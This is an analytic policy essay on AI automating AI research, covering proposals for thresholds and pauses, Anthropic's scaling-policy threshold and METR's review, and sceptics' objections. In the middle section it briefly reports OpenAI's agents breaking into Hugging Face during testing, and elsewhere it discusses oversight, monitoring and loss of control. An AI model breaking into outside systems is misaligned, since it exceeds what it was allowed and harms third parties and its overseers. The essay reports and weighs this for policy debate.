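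IFP prefers voluntary publication for information about automation itself. Building on work by Toner's group, it wants companies to reveal how often people review each type of task, how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, and how they divide compute between experiments designed by people and those designed by AI. It argues that most general technical measurements are already well known inside the leading American and Chinese companies, so publishing them would give little away. That may be true, but the company speeding up fastest has the most reason to stay quiet, and it could do so under a voluntary scheme.

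IFP also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, which is tiny compared with what the frontier companies spend. An earlier IFP proposal paired that budget with 184 staff, some of whom would work inside those companies, and gave CAISI a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. Without such staff, the government would depend on the companies to tell it that something had gone wrong, and would have nobody who could judge what they said.

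Another measure would have CAISI write guidelines for the "day after" explosive growth in AI capabilities. They would cover risk thresholds, required levels of human oversight, and plans for moving researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP stresses that companies and officials would not have to follow the guidelines exactly. It thinks most of the value would come from planning together.

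Other measures would fund better cyber and biological defences, verification technology, and joint work with China on guidelines for rapid capability growth. A further group would extend the American lead through tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, more electricity and faster construction of data centres. This last group fits the five tests least well. IFP argues that a country with a larger lead can slow down when it needs to without falling behind. But more chips and power also let companies automate more research, and no measure on the list requires anyone to use the lead to slow down. Export controls also have costs for chipmakers whether or not the feared scenario arrives.

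Some people would do less. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, favours narrow action on automated research, without government-imposed standards. There is a good argument for this restraint, because researchers don't yet know which safeguards work, and a technical standard written this year might force companies to keep using a method that fails on next year's models. But without government standards, companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves when they have crossed them.

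*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 paper by Clymer, Duan and colleagues, shows how difficult it is to define a threshold in words. It proposes four sensible safeguards: developers should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained even when AI does the training, detect agents that misuse compute, tell their governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks, and protect critical software from theft. The safeguards apply once AI agents "significantly automate or accelerate" AI development, which on any ordinary reading has already happened. A company that wanted more time could still argue for years about what "significantly" means, whereas Anthropic chose a numerical threshold.

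### Anthropic's threshold, and how the company crossed it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of safety rules. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) paraphrases its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, the company must observe, or expect, overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, is the cause.

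This is a good threshold because it has a number and a baseline, and it counts what the company expects as well as what it has measured, so a warning can come before the event. That makes what happened next a fair test of the if-then idea.

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. The company was less sure in a private version that it let METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it suspected was too high, but it still thought a figure above two was plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

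In its 5 November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

In its prospectus at the start of November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy and concluded that the company had already crossed it. She had no part in METR's assessment and saw only the public version. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models", as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It had just published safety documentation for its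 newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the whole company.

Nearly four months passed between the mid-July models and that declaration. If progress was running at twice the earlier rate, those four months amounted to about eight months of progress at the old rate. This delay is the strongest evidence from the episode for the view that warnings come too late, although this one came while people still directed the research.

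Much of the delay came from arguing over a number that nobody can measure precisely. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. METR also compared the latest year with the year before, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. With a range that wide, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If a company has to act unless it can show that it is below the threshold, Anthropic had to act in August. The argument could still be going on if somebody has to show that the company is above it. Any law that uses such a threshold should specify which rule applies and how much certainty it requires.

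### Who declares it, and what happens then

Anthropic used a document for investors to declare that its own threshold had been crossed. Its wording became franker there, perhaps partly because companies can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. But investors are an odd audience for a warning about the pace of AI, and most companies are not about to go public.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such matters to the industry at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of an enormous market. Even if Amodei is sincere, the company that declares a threshold crossed may have to bear the cost of the response, and it also controls most of the evidence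 of whether the threshold has been crossed.

An outside evaluator only partly solves this problem. METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the published version and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to make faster progress would defeat the purpose. But outsiders can't check the second condition of the threshold, because the removed material includes METR's grounds for thinking that automation was the main cause.

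A government agency could read such evidence without publishing it, as bank supervisors do with confidential accounts. The most workable arrangement is probably to require companies to hand over the data, have embedded evaluators make the estimate, and have an agency declare when the threshold has been crossed. Amodei's proposal and IFP's plans for CAISI are both broadly in line with this arrangement. The agency would need enough expert staff to disagree with a company and enough independence to do so even against the White House's wishes. That is a reason to start hiring before Congress settles on the threshold.

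Anthropic's response to its declaration was modest. On 30 November, Amodei announced the 14-day wait, a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and the transfer of more than 100 further staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Constantin notes that the wait came weeks after the company said it had met its threshold. But Amodei presented these steps as voluntary, not as a fixed consequence of crossing the threshold, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Setting a numerical threshold worked tolerably well, because the company had to estimate whether it had met it, METR could check the estimate, and the public heard the result. But the policy left the company to choose its own response once it met the threshold.

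IFP's proposal has the same weakness. Under its guidelines, crossing a threshold "would trigger consideration" of efforts to move resources. An official could decide that the moment was wrong and do nothing, while still following the plan. A preparatory policy needs a response as definite as its trigger to address the concerns of people who want a ban now. A law could, for example, impose the 60-day wait automatically on any company that met the threshold, and require the agency to give public reasons for lifting it.

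### Why counting compute can miss the models that matter

Because speed is hard to measure, a lawmaker might instead use training compute, which a company can count. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Sanders and Casar pause would begin at 10^25 operations.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that a model's capability also depends on how efficient its training methods are. Researchers often multiply training compute by this efficiency and call the product "effective compute". If a certain level of capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today and better algorithms make training four times as efficient, the same level will take 5 × 10^25. An equally capable model would then fall below California's threshold instead of above it. Finding better algorithms is a major purpose of automated AI research, so the faster recursive self-improvement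 proceeds, the sooner a fixed compute threshold will stop covering the models it was written for.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. The company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders could not have used those estimates to tell which models were below that level.

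A lower threshold would cover more of these models for a while, but it would also cover many harmless ones, and Congress would have to keep lowering it. Lawmakers could use capability tests instead, but they would again be relying on estimates that depend on access to unreleased models and on somebody's judgement about what the tests mean.

Compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, could still be useful to regulators in another way. Amodei's less favoured option is to limit all the compute a company devotes to research. This limit would cover every experiment and every working agent, even if the resulting model was small, so regulators would not have to guess which training run was dangerous. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from the company's other uses of its chips.

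## The case against making policy for these scenarios

People who want a ban and people who want to prepare agree that an intelligence explosion deserves its own policies. Others disagree, but for largely unrelated reasons, so a reply to one may not answer the others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI might improve itself but doubt that this would suddenly change the world. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, thinks people inside AI companies overrate the danger and expect it too soon. The critic Eryk Salvaggio thinks the evidence for self-improvement is weak and points out that the companies profit from the idea. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects mainly to the proposed rules.

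### From invention to adaptation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform most work, but over decades. A "normal" technology in their sense can be as important as electricity or the internet, but it has to pass through several stages before it changes many people's lives. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and companies, laws and habits adapt.

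Diffusion is the slowest stage. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric power gained little at first. The benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because owners had to rearrange whole factories around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers. Diffusion takes even longer when mistakes are dangerous. In a few hours, the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but needed more than two decades because they had to practise on real roads.

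Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speeding up AI research wouldn't make hospitals, courts or factories change any faster. They write that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because most benefits and harms come from using AI, not from developing it. So they don't have to deny that a company could automate its own research, though they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a sudden start to recursive self-improvement.

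They also expect slow adoption to protect people from misaligned AI. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a machine in charge of something important.

All this applies less to AI research than to almost any other use of AI, because the company that builds a model is also the first to use it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two ways the outside world slows developers down. Developers have to wait for a product to fail in real conditions so that it can learn from the failures, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Neither does much to slow an agent that tests a new training method on its company's own chips. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement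 (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each frontier company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands as agents joined it. By August, Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still being tested, so the break-in did not depend on anyone outside the company adopting them.

The journalist Derek Thompson argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI looks normal in its effect on the economy but abnormal in its risks. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The danger from misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, which slow diffusion does not determine.

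Another critic objects to the comparison with electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens, 2026) accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that slow adoption reflects institutions and tells us little about the technology. It uses chess as a warning. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Kasparov then argued for two decades that a person working with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless.

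This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor expect people who use AI to stay ahead of AI acting alone in most fields. They treat chess as an exception because it rewards fast calculation. They also make a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. The critic counts this among the predictions that events have falsified or soon will. As worded, though, the prediction would be wrong only if AI did clearly better than these people, not if it merely matched them.

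### The exception Narayanan allows

Narayanan returned to self-improvement on 9 July 2026, in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. The published version, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), says that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He was less cautious in 2025, saying in remarks quoted by O'Reilly that he did not think self-improvement would be an exception to the usual patterns.

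He still isn't "losing sleep over it". He argued that people in AI tend to assume self-improvement would lead almost automatically to humanlike AI, a transformed economy and superintelligence. He treats these as separate kinds of progress, none of which implies any of the others. A company's claim to have achieved self-improvement could also mean very different things. A model might propose many small changes to a training setup, test them automatically and keep the ones that worked. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", and researchers have done it for years. Or the model might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas now go into AI.

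Narayanan expects the near-term version to improve speed and efficiency, because a machine can measure those. He expects much less progress in creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. The talk's prediction about creativity already looks dated. *AI is Not Normal Technology* pointed out in May that an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and similar results have multiplied since. He could answer that mathematics fits his theory, since a computer can check a proof. But he also said language models were nowhere close to making surprising connections between distant fields, and proofs of hard theorems often depend on such connections.

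His other argument is that the outside world would hold back even a superintelligence. Developing a medical treatment often takes trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, however clever the drug's designer. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon cure every disease, but it gives little reason to expect harm to arrive slowly, because releasing a virus or attacking a power grid doesn't require a clinical trial.

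Narayanan's keynote was mainly about jobs. Its firmest conclusion was that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That could be true even if the same achievement made a catastrophe more likely. Narayanan also saw a role for governments. He said a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be a disaster for democracy, even if the systems were perfectly aligned, and that preventing it would take policy and politics.

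If the framework holds only until a discontinuity, as his exception implies, then policy based on it depends on somebody being able to tell when one has begun, though he didn't spell this out. The first signs would probably appear inside a company, months before they appeared in the economic statistics.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, a society's ability to keep working through a shock, instead of restricting AI development. Some of their proposals would protect institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets. Others would fund research on risks, bring technical experts into government and require developers of high-stakes systems to be more open. They also want early-warning systems, mandatory reports of harm, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. They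 call these policies "no regret" because the measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be.

They are less sure about a final group of measures, which would promote competition, including through models that anyone can download, and divide authority among several regulators. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course if AI's trajectory shifts.

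They oppose "extraordinary" intervention, which they identify by three features: it restricts an activity because of harms that are anticipated but not yet seen, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs.

The current public proposals differ considerably on this test. The Sanders and Casar bill has the first two features, since it acts on anticipated harm and would make ordinary users criminals, although Congress would have to pass it in the usual way. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait has only the first, because it would apply to the companies whose own systems might cause the harm. A duty to report incidents has none of these features.

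Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that AI will reach the wrong hands despite attempts to prevent it. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of inspections, diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was feasible only because enriched uranium is hard to get. They see no such bottleneck in AI. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a government trying to contain dangerous capabilities would have to keep extending its control over what people may publish and build. They would rather strengthen the defenses of likely targets. Freely available software has outperformed people at finding security flaws for years, but it has mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. They admit that the early internet was insecure, with 15-year-olds knocking major websites offline, and that schools, hospitals and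 power grids are at real risk now.

This argument is convincing for misuse, where thousands of people might get hold of a finished model, but less so for self-improvement at the frontier, which for now involves a handful of companies with computer clusters too big to hide easily. Resilience also works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from, which would not include a permanent loss of control. Better hospital software, for example, would not stop a flawed model from passing its faults on to its successor.

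Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that nobody has shown this last danger to be real. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it to YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not tell us much about the risk. They therefore want governments to reduce the uncertainty first, and to avoid limiting people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

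*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that AI is more like nuclear war than the asteroid. That seems at least partly right, since the outcome depends on decisions that companies and governments have not yet made. Even if the asteroid is the better comparison, nobody knows how long observers of AI have to take measurements, whereas astronomers had seven years.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 partly on the grounds that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A strict version of this rule would forbid governments from acting on an unprecedented event until after it had happened. Narayanan and Kapoor take a more reasonable position, favoring "evidence-seeking" policies that would require companies to reveal what others need to know to judge the risk.

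### Lambert on the culture of alarm

In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), published a week after Amodei's first essay, Lambert doubts the people raising the alarm. He argues that the competitive AI scene in San Francisco amplifies any worry about the technology. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were already anxious a year earlier, and he thinks working around thousands of productive agents will make them more anxious whether or not the danger has grown. He says the leap from incidents like the Hugging Face attack to human extinction "feels very religious".

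Lambert also recalls that in 2023 and 2024, loud debates about AI safety cast doubt on whether open-source AI had a future, and the main risks people feared did not arrive when forecast. He grants that fear makes the public pay attention, but he thinks exaggerating how soon or how bad a danger will be does damage later. He doesn't specify the damage, but it seems likely that lawmakers would needlessly restrict useful open models and that the public would stop listening before a warning that turns out to be right.

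Lambert disputes the likelihood and speed of the scenario. He accepts that AI will do more AI research, but expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which automation mostly sustains progress as each further gain becomes more expensive. He quotes Richard Ngo, a writer on AI safety, who expects people forecasting an imminent intelligence explosion to be "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". Ngo thinks superintelligence is more than eight years away, but expects AI to advance so fast before then that the people who predicted it sooner will seem to have been right.

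If Ngo's forecast is right, officials will still face change far faster than they are used to, and much of what they would need to handle an intelligence explosion would be useful anyway. A missed date is also weak evidence that a danger isn't real. People who warned in 2023 that AI agents would carry out serious cyberattacks could cite the events of July 2026 as evidence that their warnings were merely early.

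A more basic difficulty with explaining alarm by culture is that employees of frontier companies, who worry more than outsiders do, have also seen models that outsiders have not. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest in-house models are now too dangerous to release, and that some would like to stop training more models. Lambert's theory predicts this, but so does the theory that the employees are right. Lambert acknowledges that the companies may have made frightening breakthroughs that are not yet public. He leans towards the cultural explanation with "high levels of uncertainty", and says a foundational breakthrough in AI, one that took imagination, would change his mind.

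### What is the "self", and who profits from it?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Salvaggio begins his objection by asking what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. Every self-improvement loop needs a signal that indicates which changes are improvements, and something outside the loop has to supply that signal or change it when it stops being useful. He argues that a model cannot currently do this equally well for every part of itself.

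Companies now train models by setting them problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the text that led to correct ones, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has produced large gains in code and mathematics, and many of the tests behind METR's estimate of faster progress also have answers that a program can check. Salvaggio doesn't dispute these gains, but he rejects the inference that models are improving just as fast at everything else they would need to design their successors. He argues that agents with the same training tend towards the same ideas, and that in a closed loop with no new input they produce noise, like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker.

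His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Its designers gave AI agents research questions from papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents designed and ran their own studies, and the people who had written the papers graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at nearly everything else. They made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had plainly failed.

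This supports doubts about AI that works entirely alone, so it is an argument about likelihood. It applies less to what the companies do, because people at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose the problems and drop the failures, which provides the outside direction that Salvaggio says the loop needs. A company can speed up its research a great deal this way without ever taking people out of the process. The experiment also tested only the models available one summer, and later models may do better. Salvaggio expects that reply and thinks believers will find it too tempting, but models have repeatedly overcome limits that looked basic a year before.

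He also points to Anthropic's financial interest. The company commissioned METR's report, removed some of the evidence from it, and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A story about AI that builds better AI is worth a lot to such a company. This is a good reason to want outside checks on everything it publishes, but it doesn't show that the story is false. A regulator who dismissed every warning from a company with a financial interest would have to ignore nearly everyone who has seen the unreleased models.

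### Sacks on regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve the industry instead. Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now helps lead the president's council of science advisers, thinks Amodei's plan is an obvious case. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote on X that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a company that sells a single family of models. He added that audits and evaluators would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

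In September, Sacks advised the companies to slow down if they thought they should. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he rejected an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability. He thinks the threat of lawsuits and market pressure already discipline them. Sacks also thinks the fears are overblown, telling CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." But the charge of regulatory capture doesn't depend on that, because a rule can favour the companies that wrote it even if the danger is real. It is an argument about whether government action would help.

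Some of his opponents share the suspicion. Karpf, who wants much stronger regulation, writes that every one of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt testing that it already does. He is scathing about embedded evaluators without the force of law. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator who works among its staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check Enron. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. Both writers see regulatory capture as a reason for government to write the rules itself.

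On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Support for limits from Anthropic's rivals is compatible with Sacks's account, because regulatory capture can benefit all the large companies at the expense of small ones.

The better reply is that lawmakers can choose whom a rule covers. A law that applied only to companies spending billions of dollars on AI research would not affect a firm that adapts a small model for its own accounts department. Sacks's point is stronger if regulators try to cover every model that might be dangerous, as some safety advocates would like, because small models can be risky too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Algorithmic progress will increase the pressure to regulate small models by making them more capable.

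Liability is a weaker substitute than Sacks suggests. It works when a victim can prove who caused the harm and the company can pay for it. From 9 December the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim will not have to show that the maker was careless. That should help with ordinary accidents. But no court can compensate people for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or destroys the court. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not alarmists, write that a company could become so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort, since "it might take down civilization with it". Sacks also advises companies to slow down voluntarily, but each would have to do so alone while its competitors carried on.

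### Measures that sceptics and planners both want

The sceptics disagree less with people who want to prepare than the arguments suggest. Several of Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies, such as incident reports and more technical experts in government, are also on IFP's low-regret list, although IFP starts from the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course also resembles an if-then commitment, but they don't say what would trigger the change.

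Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) also want independent evaluators to study companies' claims properly. In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted the result as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

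More disclosure would help test the other sceptics' views too. Lambert can't tell whether the companies have made a frightening breakthrough, and Salvaggio doesn't know which tests METR used. If Sacks wants courts to discipline AI developers, plaintiffs will need records of what went wrong. A sceptic can support disclosure without supporting a speed limit or a ban.

The two sides disagree about openly available models, which Narayanan and Kapoor see as a source of resilience and others see as a capability that nobody can take back. They also disagree about whether to write restrictions into law before anyone needs them. But the measures both sides support have made little more progress than the disputed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan complained in May that the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, even though both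 sides wanted all three. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but VandeHei and Allen report that there were still no new laws by early December.

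## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

How urgently governments need any of these measures depends partly on whether AI is already speeding up the research that makes AI more capable. If it is, delay is risky. If AI mostly saves researchers some typing, governments have more time to prepare. A faster worker doesn't necessarily produce more useful research, and more research doesn't necessarily bring the next model sooner, yet people tend to cite whichever number is most striking. The pace at which models improve matters most for policy, but it is hard to tell how much of that pace is due to AI because companies have also been adding chips and staff.

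### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best attempt so far to measure that pace is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Brinsa recounts that from 12 August to 29 October, the company let a small METR team see internal training data and test results for unreleased models, and ask its researchers how to interpret them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team also studied training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's scores for them.

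The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for combining many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the company's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

The choice of method matters more. If a model goes from 90 to 95 correct answers on a 100-question test, how much it has improved depends on how much harder the additional five questions are, which can't be determined from the scores alone. When METR varied its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica notes that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason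 is that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster.

Most of the team still concluded, partly from evidence they could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The newest unreleased models had made a lasting speed-up seem more likely than a single jump. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a combination of the two also fits quite well, with a jump when Claude Mythos arrived and then progress at 1.63 times the old rate, which is still a considerable speed-up.

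The scores do not show what caused the speed-up. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If the pace had doubled and the effects of the causes add together, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas.

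But METR thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster period began. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, it credited the gains it could identify to human research, but did not publish the details. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. The 80% figure is the informed opinion of people who saw far more than other outsiders, but nobody else can reproduce their reasoning.

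Anthropic invited METR in but did not pay for the work. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation, although AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens (units of usage). METR isn't short of money, as its *Updates* page records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August. But it does need access from companies, and a company that disliked a report could decline to invite it back. In this case METR went further than Anthropic had in public, so there is little sign that it held back to please Anthropic.

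Anthropic decided which confidential evidence readers could see, though METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. METR could say when evidence was missing and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. His agreement gives the conclusions little extra support because Anthropic has a financial interest in them.

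### The public frontier

Scores for released models provide less support for a recent speed-up. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the highest score on its index, across all companies, had risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate did not increase even though agents took over a great deal of coding in those two years.

Using METR's chart, dprkay estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15. Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the company used to advance at about the speed of the public frontier and now advances at about twice that speed. Much of the difference comes from models that the public has not used. According to Globaia, METR's estimate is higher than the one in Anthropic's documentation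 mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

Epoch AI did find an earlier acceleration, when companies introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this reasoning had improved by about 6 points a year, and the pace then more than doubled. In April, Epoch AI reported that three of its four measures of capability had accelerated around that time. The fourth, which did not, used WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent training had not focused on working under such tight limits.

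That episode is a reason to be careful about crediting AI agents with faster progress. Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code when reasoning models arrived, so a new training method could more than double the pace of progress with little of their help, and another could do so again. METR's comparison period also started in March 2024, about six months before the first reasoning models, which may make the earlier rate look slower.

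### What Anthropic's own numbers measure

Anthropic's published figures are more dramatic than METR's, largely because each Anthropic figure describes one part of the work. Anthropic reported that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase. This is good evidence that people have changed how they work, but it is nearly useless as a measure of speed, because a company whose engineers dictated every line to a machine could report 100% without saving any time.

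Another test, which does measure speed, gives each new Anthropic model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude is clearly better than people at this kind of task, but Anthropic sets the goal and the checks in advance. The result also does not mean that the company can train its real models 52 times faster, because engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy waste from such expensive training runs.

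Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds in ordinary coding sessions. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged success, and Anthropic acknowledges that changes in the mix of work can temporarily shift the rate, but a rise that large is unlikely to be all noise.

The alignment project comes closest to measuring research itself, because the agents designed their own experiments. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers closed 23%. The agents worked for 800 hours, though, about ten times as many as two people work in a week. They were cheap enough that a company would gladly accept the extra hours. The agents also had a numerical score to improve, which most research problems lack until somebody thinks of one.

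Anthropic's test of research judgement shows a weaker result for AI when both sets of cases are counted. The best model chose a better next step 64% of the time when researchers had taken a wrong turn, but models did so only about 20% of the time when the researchers' next move was already strong. The overall result therefore depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they do so at one decision in ten, these rates imply that the model would beat them at about 24% of decisions. They would have to go wrong about two-thirds of the time for the model to beat them at half of decisions. Researchers could still gain from using the model for second opinions if they can tell good advice from bad.

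### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate by how much.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and the rest thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. A standard economic formula then gives research output as the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. If code grows eightfold and the other work stays the same, output grows only by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8.

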